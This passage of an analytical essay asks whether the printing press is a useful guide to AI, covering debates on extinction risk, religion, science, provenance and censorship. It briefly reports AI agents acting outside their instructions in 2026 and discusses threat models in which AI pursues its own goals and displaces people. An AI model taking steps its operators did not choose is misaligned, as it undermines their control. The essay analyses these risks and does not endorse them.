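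Cowen answered on 30 March in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), where he called Alexander's version a "gross misrepresentation". Among other things, he said that Alexander had ignored Knightian uncertainty, economists' term for situations in which nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes. This is a reasonable defence against Alexander's 50 per cent, but it also counts against Cowen's earlier description of extinction as a "distant possibility", which is a low probability expressed in words.

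Cowen's other complaint, a better one, was that Alexander had left out the fifth premise, that AI is coming anyway. His reasons were that consumers liked chatbots, the systems cost little to run, several institutions already had them, and China would not stop. He also doubted that anyone could do much more for safety before seeing more of the technology.

Even if all this is true, it does not follow that people should go ahead at full speed. Cowen had imagined a critic asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied that if everyone has to board some plane eventually, he would work on aeroplane safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young economist who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, accepted that AI was coming and that America had to stay ahead of China. His *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* nevertheless proposed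 a crash programme of alignment research and independent tests of powerful models before their release. Accepting Cowen's fifth premise therefore leaves most of the practical questions undecided.

Aschenbrenner also recalled that a year earlier, Cowen had said forecasts of imminent human-level AI made his head hurt. Those forecasts had since looked much better than Cowen's doubts. This is only a modest embarrassment for Cowen, because he accepts that people can predict the short term and had already changed his mind about AI progress.

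### Which past cases count?

The dispute over the second premise is about the reference class, the past cases used to forecast a new one. Cowen uses fire, printing and fossil fuels. Mowshowitz agrees with him about nearly all of history's inventions, and says he would agree about AI if it were only a tool. But he expects AI that is faster and more capable than people to pursue its own goals, and thinks the relevant precedents are the many cases in which something powerful displaced something weaker.

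Mowshowitz also rejects the idea that extinction is one specific scenario among many. He argues that a great many different futures lead to people losing control, and that most of those turn out badly, so a bad outcome may be likely even if each path to it is unlikely. This is a good reply to radical agnosticism as Cowen stated it, but it depends on most of the paths leading to the same outcome. Mowshowitz supports that claim with general arguments about intelligence and power, and with few historical cases.

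Aschenbrenner compared AI to weapons. He wrote that human-level AI would be like having 100 million of the world's best researchers available for tasks such as designing a bioweapon, and he wanted the kind of reliable control over it that governments want over nuclear missiles. He considered the Cold War and the disappearance of the Neanderthals to be historical precedents also.

Alexander thinks people can trade such comparisons indefinitely, which he calls "reference class tennis". One side lists a hundred important inventions, from farming onwards, and points out that humanity survived them all. The other says that a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times, and that the earlier one died out each time.

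A simple formula shows how much the choice matters. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed the rule of succession, which estimates the probability of an event from a count of past cases alone. If the event happened in s of n cases, the rule gives its probability in the next case as (s + 1)/(n + 2). The rule assumes that before the first case, every underlying rate between 0 and 100 per cent was equally plausible.

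As an illustration, take five past technologies, say fire, farming, printing, steam power and electricity, none of which wiped out humanity. The rule gives 1/(5 + 2), or about 14 per cent, for the sixth. This is no estimate of the risk from AI. It shows that five good outcomes are compatible with quite a high risk in the next case, so a short benign record proves little. Alexander's two lists give very different answers:

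| Past cases | Number | Ended in extinction | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five technologies | 5 | 0 | 1/7, about 14% |
| Major inventions | 100 | 0 | 1/102, about 1% |
| Successor species | 12 | 12 | 13/14, about 93% |

The species list is questionable, and Alexander offered it only as a counterargument. Two of the species he named, *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus*, seem to have coexisted in Kenya for perhaps half a million years.

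The lists of inventions also suffer from survivorship bias. If some earlier technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to compile a list, so every list shows no extinctions, whether the technologies were safe or people were lucky. Laplace's rule also assumes that the next technology has the same underlying chance of causing extinction as the earlier ones. Cowen thinks AI is comparable to printing in this respect, but Mowshowitz disagrees, so the calculation cannot settle their argument.

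### Splitting religions or blending them

Cowen does not always practise radical agnosticism. The 2023 essay predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. In a talk at Google DeepMind, excerpted in New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on AI* (2025), he said that AI would "basically cure everything" in perhaps 30 or 40 years. This is a fairly specific long-run scenario. He may hold it loosely, but people who worry about extinction could say the same of their own scenarios.

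Cowen's most detailed use of the printing press is about religion. In *Can AI Help Us Find God?*, a Free Press article that he announced on Marginal Revolution in January 2026, he wrote that printing had changed Christianity, "ultimately cleaving it into multiple branches", and that AI would probably do the same to today's religions. He argues that AI systems already know more about the Bible and the Quran than most human specialists, and that priests, who have always formed bonds with people partly by answering their questions, will lose some of that work. He suggests that services may become more ecstatic as churches offer what only people can provide, while believers who want information stay at home with an AI. He also notes that Greece and Rome had many oracles, and thinks an AI that gives good advice could slowly acquire a spiritual role without a new creed.

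At DeepMind, Cowen had described the result differently. He expected AIs to act as oracles that blend religions, so that people would be "part Christian, part Buddhist, part something else" and find this natural. But printing split Christianity, which Eisenstein attributes partly to print making old differences harder to blur. If AI blurs those differences again, it will have the opposite effect. Cowen uses the printing press to judge how large the change will be, but he bases his view of its direction on his own impression of chatbots.

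The prediction may also be hard to check. Cowen expects many people to remain monotheists in name, so a survey of religious affiliation could miss the change. The blogger William Benzon, who posted the extract, thought Japan was already a bit like this, with individuals drawing on Shinto, Buddhism and Christianity. This makes the outcome easier to believe, but also shows that it can happen without AI.

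The investor Daniel Gross had already described the effect of language models as "a kind of Reformation in reverse". Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Gross on the printing press and GPT* quotes a 2024 interview in which he called a language model a kind of "anti-book". In his view, a book spreads an argument and persuades people to act on it, while a language model reduces an ideology to a few lines and puts it beside similar ones. A vegan, in his example, may then notice that her convictions resemble somebody else's. Gross offered no evidence that summaries have this effect on believers. The Reformation also relied heavily on short pamphlets, which seem to have made Luther's readers more committed.

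Kissinger and his co-authors also thought that AI reversed what printing did, but they feared it could lead to more faith rather than less. They wrote that a seemingly all-knowing machine that nobody can understand might bring back "mystic religiosity".

In May 2026 Cowen gave a more sceptical forecast in *Robert Wright's the God Test*, a Marginal Revolution post about a book on AI and awe. He expected much of the coming transformation to consist of disguised arguments over relative status. That description would fit the Reformation quite well, since many princes who adopted the new beliefs also acquired Church property.

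### Witches, newspapers and patience

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari draws a darker lesson from printing in *Nexus* (2024). He argues against the view, which he considers naive, that more information leads to truth and that the cure for bad speech is more speech. As Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* explains, his counterexample is the witch hunts, which he blames on printed stories of a vast satanic conspiracy. Wink (2025), in *Information has no essential link to truth*, repeats his point that the *Malleus maleficarum* far outsold Copernicus's book. Harari also calls it a myth that Gutenberg brought Europe modern science. In an interview that Coconote transcribed, he said that almost two hundred years passed before science flourished, and that the main effects of print in the meantime were religious wars and witch hunts.

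Sales understate Copernicus's influence, because astronomers widely used Reinhold's tables. The statistical link between the *Malleus* and witch trials is also weaker than Harari's account suggests. His chronology is too neat, since the worst hunts came between about 1560 and 1630, more than a century after Gutenberg, when Tycho, Kepler and Galileo were at work. Kepler helped defend his mother against a charge of witchcraft, and she spent fourteen months in custody before her release in 1621. But the fact that printers were selling astronomy and demonology in the same decades supports Harari's main point, that a flood of information does not by itself separate truth from falsehood.

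Harari does not think AI will repeat the history of printing. One chapter of *Nexus* covers how computers differ from printing presses, and he told the IMF (2024) that AI is the first technology able to make decisions and create ideas by itself. He uses the witch hunts as evidence about information in general.

Jeff Jarvis, an American journalism professor, recommends patience because of the same long delay. In *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* (2023), he points out that newspapers, the essay and the modern novel appeared only about a century and a half after Gutenberg. He concludes that it is too early to know what the internet will become, and warns against regulating it in a panic. Neither Jarvis, who focuses on the inventions of those years, nor Harari, who focuses on the victims, shows that a later technology must follow printing's timetable.

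### How much credit does the press deserve?

Cowen's claim that printing was worth the wars it brought depends on his claim that it enabled the scientific and industrial revolutions. Benzon disputed the second claim in New Savanna's *Stop it! The printing press did not create the Enlightenment* (2023). He wrote that printing spread thoughts but could not create them. He and the linguist David Hays had earlier given the central role to algorithmic calculation, arithmetic by fixed rules with Arabic numerals, which reached Europe early in the thirteenth century.

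Before arithmetic had fixed rules, people worked out sums case by case, and a talented reckoner got the right answer more often than others. With the rules, everyone who follows them gets the same result and can check everyone else's. Hays and Benzon argue that this made numbers seem to exist independently of the person calculating, and prepared people for experiments that others could repeat. Combined with Europe's growing stock of machines, it suggested that the universe ran like a clock.

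This explains where the idea of a checkable procedure came from, which printing alone does not. It doesn't explain the timing well, because Europeans had the new arithmetic for about four centuries before Newton, and Indian and Islamic mathematicians had it for longer without a scientific revolution. Printing could be part of the missing explanation, since it made arithmetic manuals available to merchants and craftsmen from the late fifteenth century. Cowen's claim still holds if "enabling" means that printing was one necessary ingredient, but then he cannot credit the press alone for the benefits he attributes to it.

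Benzon also suspects that crediting machines with ideas encourages people to see technological progress as inevitable. He is criticizing Cowen's fifth premise as much as his first.

Sonja Drimmer, a historian of art and books, disputes a cruder claim that she hears from promoters of AI, which she takes as the title of *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge* (Drimmer, 2025). She argues that "the printing press" could mean making copies by pressing, which Mesopotamian seals did thousands of years earlier, or Gutenberg's machine, which needed paper, roads, boats and customers who could already read. Printing made a product cheaper but did not give anyone a vote, and cheaper products are not always good for democracy. She adds that much of what printers sold was not knowledge.

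Some of this is pedantic, since most people who say "democratized" only mean that more people could get hold of something. In that sense the slogan is partly true, because books did become far cheaper. But most Europeans in 1500 could not read them, and schools and churches took centuries to change that. Drimmer also notes that people who repeat the slogan rarely say specifically what AI will do.

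## Which features of printing carry over to AI, and what do they predict?

Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), three researchers at Google, try to make such comparisons more specific in *AI is (not) the new*. They point out that calling AI a new printing press could mean that it spreads information widely, undermines established authorities or changes culture quickly, and that each meaning suggests a different lesson. They want anyone who compares two technologies to name the practice affected, the principle by which the technology organizes that practice, and the mechanism that produces the effect. Naming the practice matters because one technology can have quite different effects in different settings. The telegraph, for example, got news to readers sooner and made modern speculation possible in commodity markets.

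They then divide the consequences into two kinds. Structural consequences follow from how a technology works, so any use of it makes them possible. Contingent consequences depend on what people and institutions choose. For printing, they classify the ability to produce thousands of identical texts as structural, and the split in the Church as contingent, because it depended on translators of the Bible and on princes who protected reformers. Italy had many presses but few Protestants, which supports the second classification.

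Their main example from AI is the loss of provenance, the traceable origin of a statement. An index or a search engine points the reader to a source. A language model breaks its training texts into fragments of words, learns which fragments tend to follow which, and builds its answer one fragment at a time. Claims from a scientific paper and from a chat forum can therefore come out in the same confident prose. Qadri and her co-authors consider this loss structural. They think that letting a model look up documents first only reduces the loss, because the model still rewrites what it finds. They also think that adding citations afterwards does not repair it.

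### Is the loss of sources built in?

The three acknowledge that people can dispute which features are structural and which are contingent, and they count too many as structural. For example, they write that printing permanently eliminated the errors of hand copying. But early printers often corrected a page partway through a run and still used the uncorrected sheets, so copies of one edition could differ. The press made nearly identical copies possible, but as Johns argued, dependable editions also took a lot of human work.

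The claim about language models is also too strong. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes how researchers got Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to generate the entire first Harry Potter novel with a 99.2 per cent match to the original. Most of the differences were in formatting or spelling, since the model produced American spellings and the researchers compared its output with a British edition. So a model can retain a source almost word for word, although a novel that so many people have copied and quoted online is an extreme case.

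Some sources may also be recoverable. In *AI as social technology*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi write that someone with the right access to a model and its training texts can trace an output back to individual sources. Such methods estimate which texts made an answer more likely, which is much less useful than a footnote. Few outsiders have the necessary access, but companies decide who gets it, so that could change.

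Citations are also more useful than Qadri and her co-authors allow. A reader who wants to check a claim needs a source that supports it, and it hardly matters whether the model got the claim from that source. Historians also write sentences from memory and look up the reference later. The better objection is that people who already have a finished answer have little reason to open the citations.

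### How the two technologies differ

Qadri and her co-authors mostly compare language models with indexes and encyclopedias. Applying their method to the press shows a more basic difference. Printing changed how people reproduced texts that someone had already written, such as Luther's pamphlets, whereas language models change how people compose texts.

| Feature | Early printing | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
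| What became cheap | Copying a finished text | Composing a new one |
| Consistency | Nearly identical copies | Answers that vary from one request to the next |
| Sources | Often a named author, printer and page | Many texts blended, sometimes with links |
| Producers | Workshops in 205 cities by 1500 | A few leading developers, plus open-weight models |
| Spread | Decades | Years |

Because a model's answers vary, no single list of errata can cover its errors, which makes them harder to correct. But millions of people use exact copies of the same model, with the same tendencies. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) notes that models are most accurate about what is common in their training data and least accurate about what is rare, which could make culture more uniform. AI may therefore standardize what people read even though its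 answers vary.

Fixity also came up in *Patrick Collison — Why Silicon Valley's most talented should leave*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with the head of the payments company Stripe around the start of 2024. Collison credited the French sociologist Bruno Latour with an idea much like Eisenstein's account of Tycho, that printing helped science by making knowledge more rigid and therefore easier to refute. Collison thought companies that write things down gain something similar. Patel added that such companies might be the first to benefit from AI, because a model can read their documents but has no access to what people only said aloud.

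This is a reasonable argument that AI makes existing records more valuable, but it does not show that AI's own answers will be as fixed as print. A chatbot that answers the same question differently the next day is closer to a careless copyist. Companies with a lot of writing may not keep their advantage, since software can now transcribe meetings cheaply.

The number of producers probably matters most for politics. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, so few companies do it, and Farrell and his co-authors worry that the owners will take most of the benefit and leave the people who wrote the training texts worse off. Open-weight models do the most to offset this concentration. Their developers publish the trained parameters, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 70B, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter a copy. No government can recall all the copies, just as the emperor could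 not recall Luther's pamphlets. However, most people who run these models still depend on somebody else to train the next one, whereas a workman who left Mainz knew the whole craft.

AI has also spread much faster than printing did. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in 2023 and 1.2 billion weekly users in all by September 2026. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) gives one reason: printing had to wait for presses, a supply of paper and a publishing trade, while conversational AI runs on digital equipment people already have. But rapid adoption is weak evidence that the consequences will come as rapidly, since printing was well established in Europe decades before the Reformation.

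### Does AI only pass on what people already know?

Some researchers think that language models, like printing presses, cannot come up with new ideas. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, described the models as cultural technologies, like writing, print and libraries, which help people learn what others have found out. Progress also needs innovation, which in their account comes from contact with a changing world. They concluded that models could make known information easier to access, "even though they are not innovators themselves".

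They based this partly on a test of everyday ingenuity. In one problem, someone has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. The options are a coffee lid, which belongs with cups but doesn't help; a plant pot, which looks wrong but would work; and a succulent. Across such problems, children aged three to seven picked the useful object 85 per cent of the time and adults 96 per cent. The language models, which included GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude, did much worse and tended to choose the lid, though they were almost as good as people at saying which objects go together.

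In another experiment, children played with a machine that lit up when they put certain blocks on it, and even four-year-olds worked out which blocks mattered. Language models given a written account of what the children did struggled to find the rule. The comparison was a little unfair, since the children chose their own experiments and the models only read about them.

Farrell, Gopnik and their co-authors extended the argument in *Science* in 2025 by comparing large models with markets and bureaucracies as well as print. A market price, for example, also compresses what millions of people know into something others can use. They wrote that making the models bigger would not turn them into intelligent agents, but accepted that some future system might be one. In a blog post, Shalizi (2025) called the models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

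That description became much harder to defend on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians widely considered it the most important open problem in their field. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the journalist Kai Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

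Claude could not have retrieved this proof, because no text contained it. A defender of the cultural-technology view might reply that Claude recombined existing mathematics and that Alpöge guided it. But human mathematicians also recombine existing results and get help from colleagues.

A better defence is that Gopnik and her co-authors doubted only what a system could learn from human text and images. Innovation, they argued, needs some test against the world. Lean supplies such a test for mathematics by rejecting invalid steps, however plausible they sound. Developers also now train models on whether their solutions work, not only on what people have written. The 2023 paper may have been right about text alone, and its title said that models could not "(yet)" do what children can, but its conclusion does not fit the systems of 2026.

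AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, also acted outside their instructions several times in 2026. Printing presses printed only what people chose to print. Farrell and Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, call it a "category error" to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They may be right about motives, but a system that takes steps its operator did not choose is a problem whether or not it has motives. Their comparison with markets is more useful here than the one with print, because markets also produce results that nobody intended.

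The cultural-technology view still describes much ordinary use of AI quite well. Farrell and his co-authors write that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

### Is AI a new revolution or part of an old one?

Palmer regards the personal computer, the internet, the mobile phone, social media and generative AI as successive waves of one revolution, as pamphlets and newspapers were waves of print. In a conversation published as *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (Liu, Palmer and Erkers, 2026), she says "we're having one Gutenberg revolution: the computer," in answer to people in Silicon Valley who often ask her whether they are living through six, ten years apart.

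A good deal supports this, since language models learned from text that people had already put online, and their users reach them through phones and computers they already owned. But by the same reasoning Gutenberg's press was only a late wave of writing, a view close to that of some of the scholars Chartier described. Palmer's waves of print also all multiplied texts that people had written, whereas AI can produce new ones. A search engine, for example, can find a proof only if somebody has already published it.

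Which historical evidence to use depends on how one classifies AI. If AI is another wave of computing, the last thirty years of the internet are a better guide than the sixteenth century. If machines that can compose and reason are a new kind of change, both periods may be misleading.

### Five predictions

The best-supported prediction is that institutions will adjust slowly. Farrell and his co-authors point out that people had to work for a long time after printing arrived to establish editors, peer review and libel law. The delay came from how long people take to agree on rules, so it should happen with AI too. Palmer was more hopeful in 2023. She expected AI to spread faster than print, but thought that people now understood safety nets and had centuries of examples to learn from. She also argued that each generation learns to see through new kinds of fakes, and gave the example of propaganda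 from the world wars, which now looks clumsy. This is weak evidence, because the propaganda was made for a different audience from the one that now finds it clumsy.

The prediction would be wrong if, by 2030, most schools, courts and scientific journals had settled on rules for AI that worked. Some institutions have already moved quickly. For example, the Lean community judged Alpöge's proof by four criteria that a mathematics blog had published eight days before he released the proof.

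Printing weakened gatekeepers because a pamphlet that one city banned could appear in the next. AI fully shares this feature only where people run open-weight models. A chatbot can draft a legal letter or answer a question about scripture, which takes some work away from lawyers and priests, but a few companies handle most requests and can refuse them. Authority may move from the old gatekeepers to these companies. The prediction that AI will weaken gatekeepers would look less likely if, ten years from now, most people got their answers from three or four developers whose rules determined what they could find out.

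New censorship is almost certain, because rulers fear texts they don't control, and AI produces many of them. China has imposed content rules on public chatbots since 2023. The analogy also predicts that censorship will often fail, as it did in the Holy Roman Empire, but that failure depended on having many printers under many governments. A government can change what a chatbot tells every user at once by giving orders to only a few companies, though open-weight models are harder to control. The prediction of failure would be wrong for a country that kept most of its people from using banned models for decades, even though copies were freely available abroad.

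The case for religious division is much weaker, because it depends on fixity. Chatbots that blend their sources and adapt their answers to the person asking may well soften old disputes, as Cowen expects. The division of the Church also depended on princes, and nobody knows who would fill their role now. If the prediction of division is right, new religious bodies should form around different AI systems or their teachings. If heavy users of AI stayed in their churches, or their beliefs became more alike, that would be evidence against the prediction.

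AI will probably speed up science, but perhaps not for the reasons that printing did. Eisenstein attributes printing's effect on science to stable texts that many readers could compare and correct. AI's answers are less stable, but AI can do some of the research itself, and computers can do some of the checking. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) ran the new proof through a second, independently written checker, which examined about 1.5 million statements and found no errors.

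The proof is hard for people to read. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran past 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide, but it still leaves thirteen of the necessary steps without a full proof. Astronomers had to be able to use Reinhold's tables to benefit from them, and mathematicians will similarly want to know why the proof works.

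A lasting acceleration would be less likely if later researchers rarely built on results that AI had found. If AI speeds up mathematics and programming, where computers can check the results, much more than history or sociology, then automatic checking explains the speedup better than anything AI has in common with printing does.

### Where printing gives no guidance

Printing put some people out of work, as commercial copyists lost business, but it created jobs for typesetters, editors and publishers. The printed forms Stallybrass describes also created more writing to do by hand. People could move into the new jobs because printing had automated only the copying. If AI can do both the old jobs and the new ones, we can't use the copyists' experience to predict how it will affect workers.

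Liu, the novelist in conversation with Palmer, argues that employers made workers easy to replace with language models by turning work such as customer service into scripts. This is plausible for call centres, but language models have also helped to prove results in number theory, which nobody had reduced to a script.

Printing also provides no precedent for a technology that pursues goals or one that could kill everyone. People used presses to promote wars and witch-hunts, but the presses did not choose targets or resist anyone who tried to stop them. The fact that printing has not killed everyone in five centuries is no evidence about machines that might be able to.

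Forecasters who disagree about these risks have to argue from other evidence. In November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil appeared in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by Patel (2026). Kokotajlo put the chance that a rapid burst of AI progress would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50 per cent, and Erdil put it at around 20 per cent. They also disagreed about how such systems would treat people, and about how much it matters that today's systems are mostly nice. To settle these disagreements, they would need to know how far AI can automate its own development and how training affects a system's goals.
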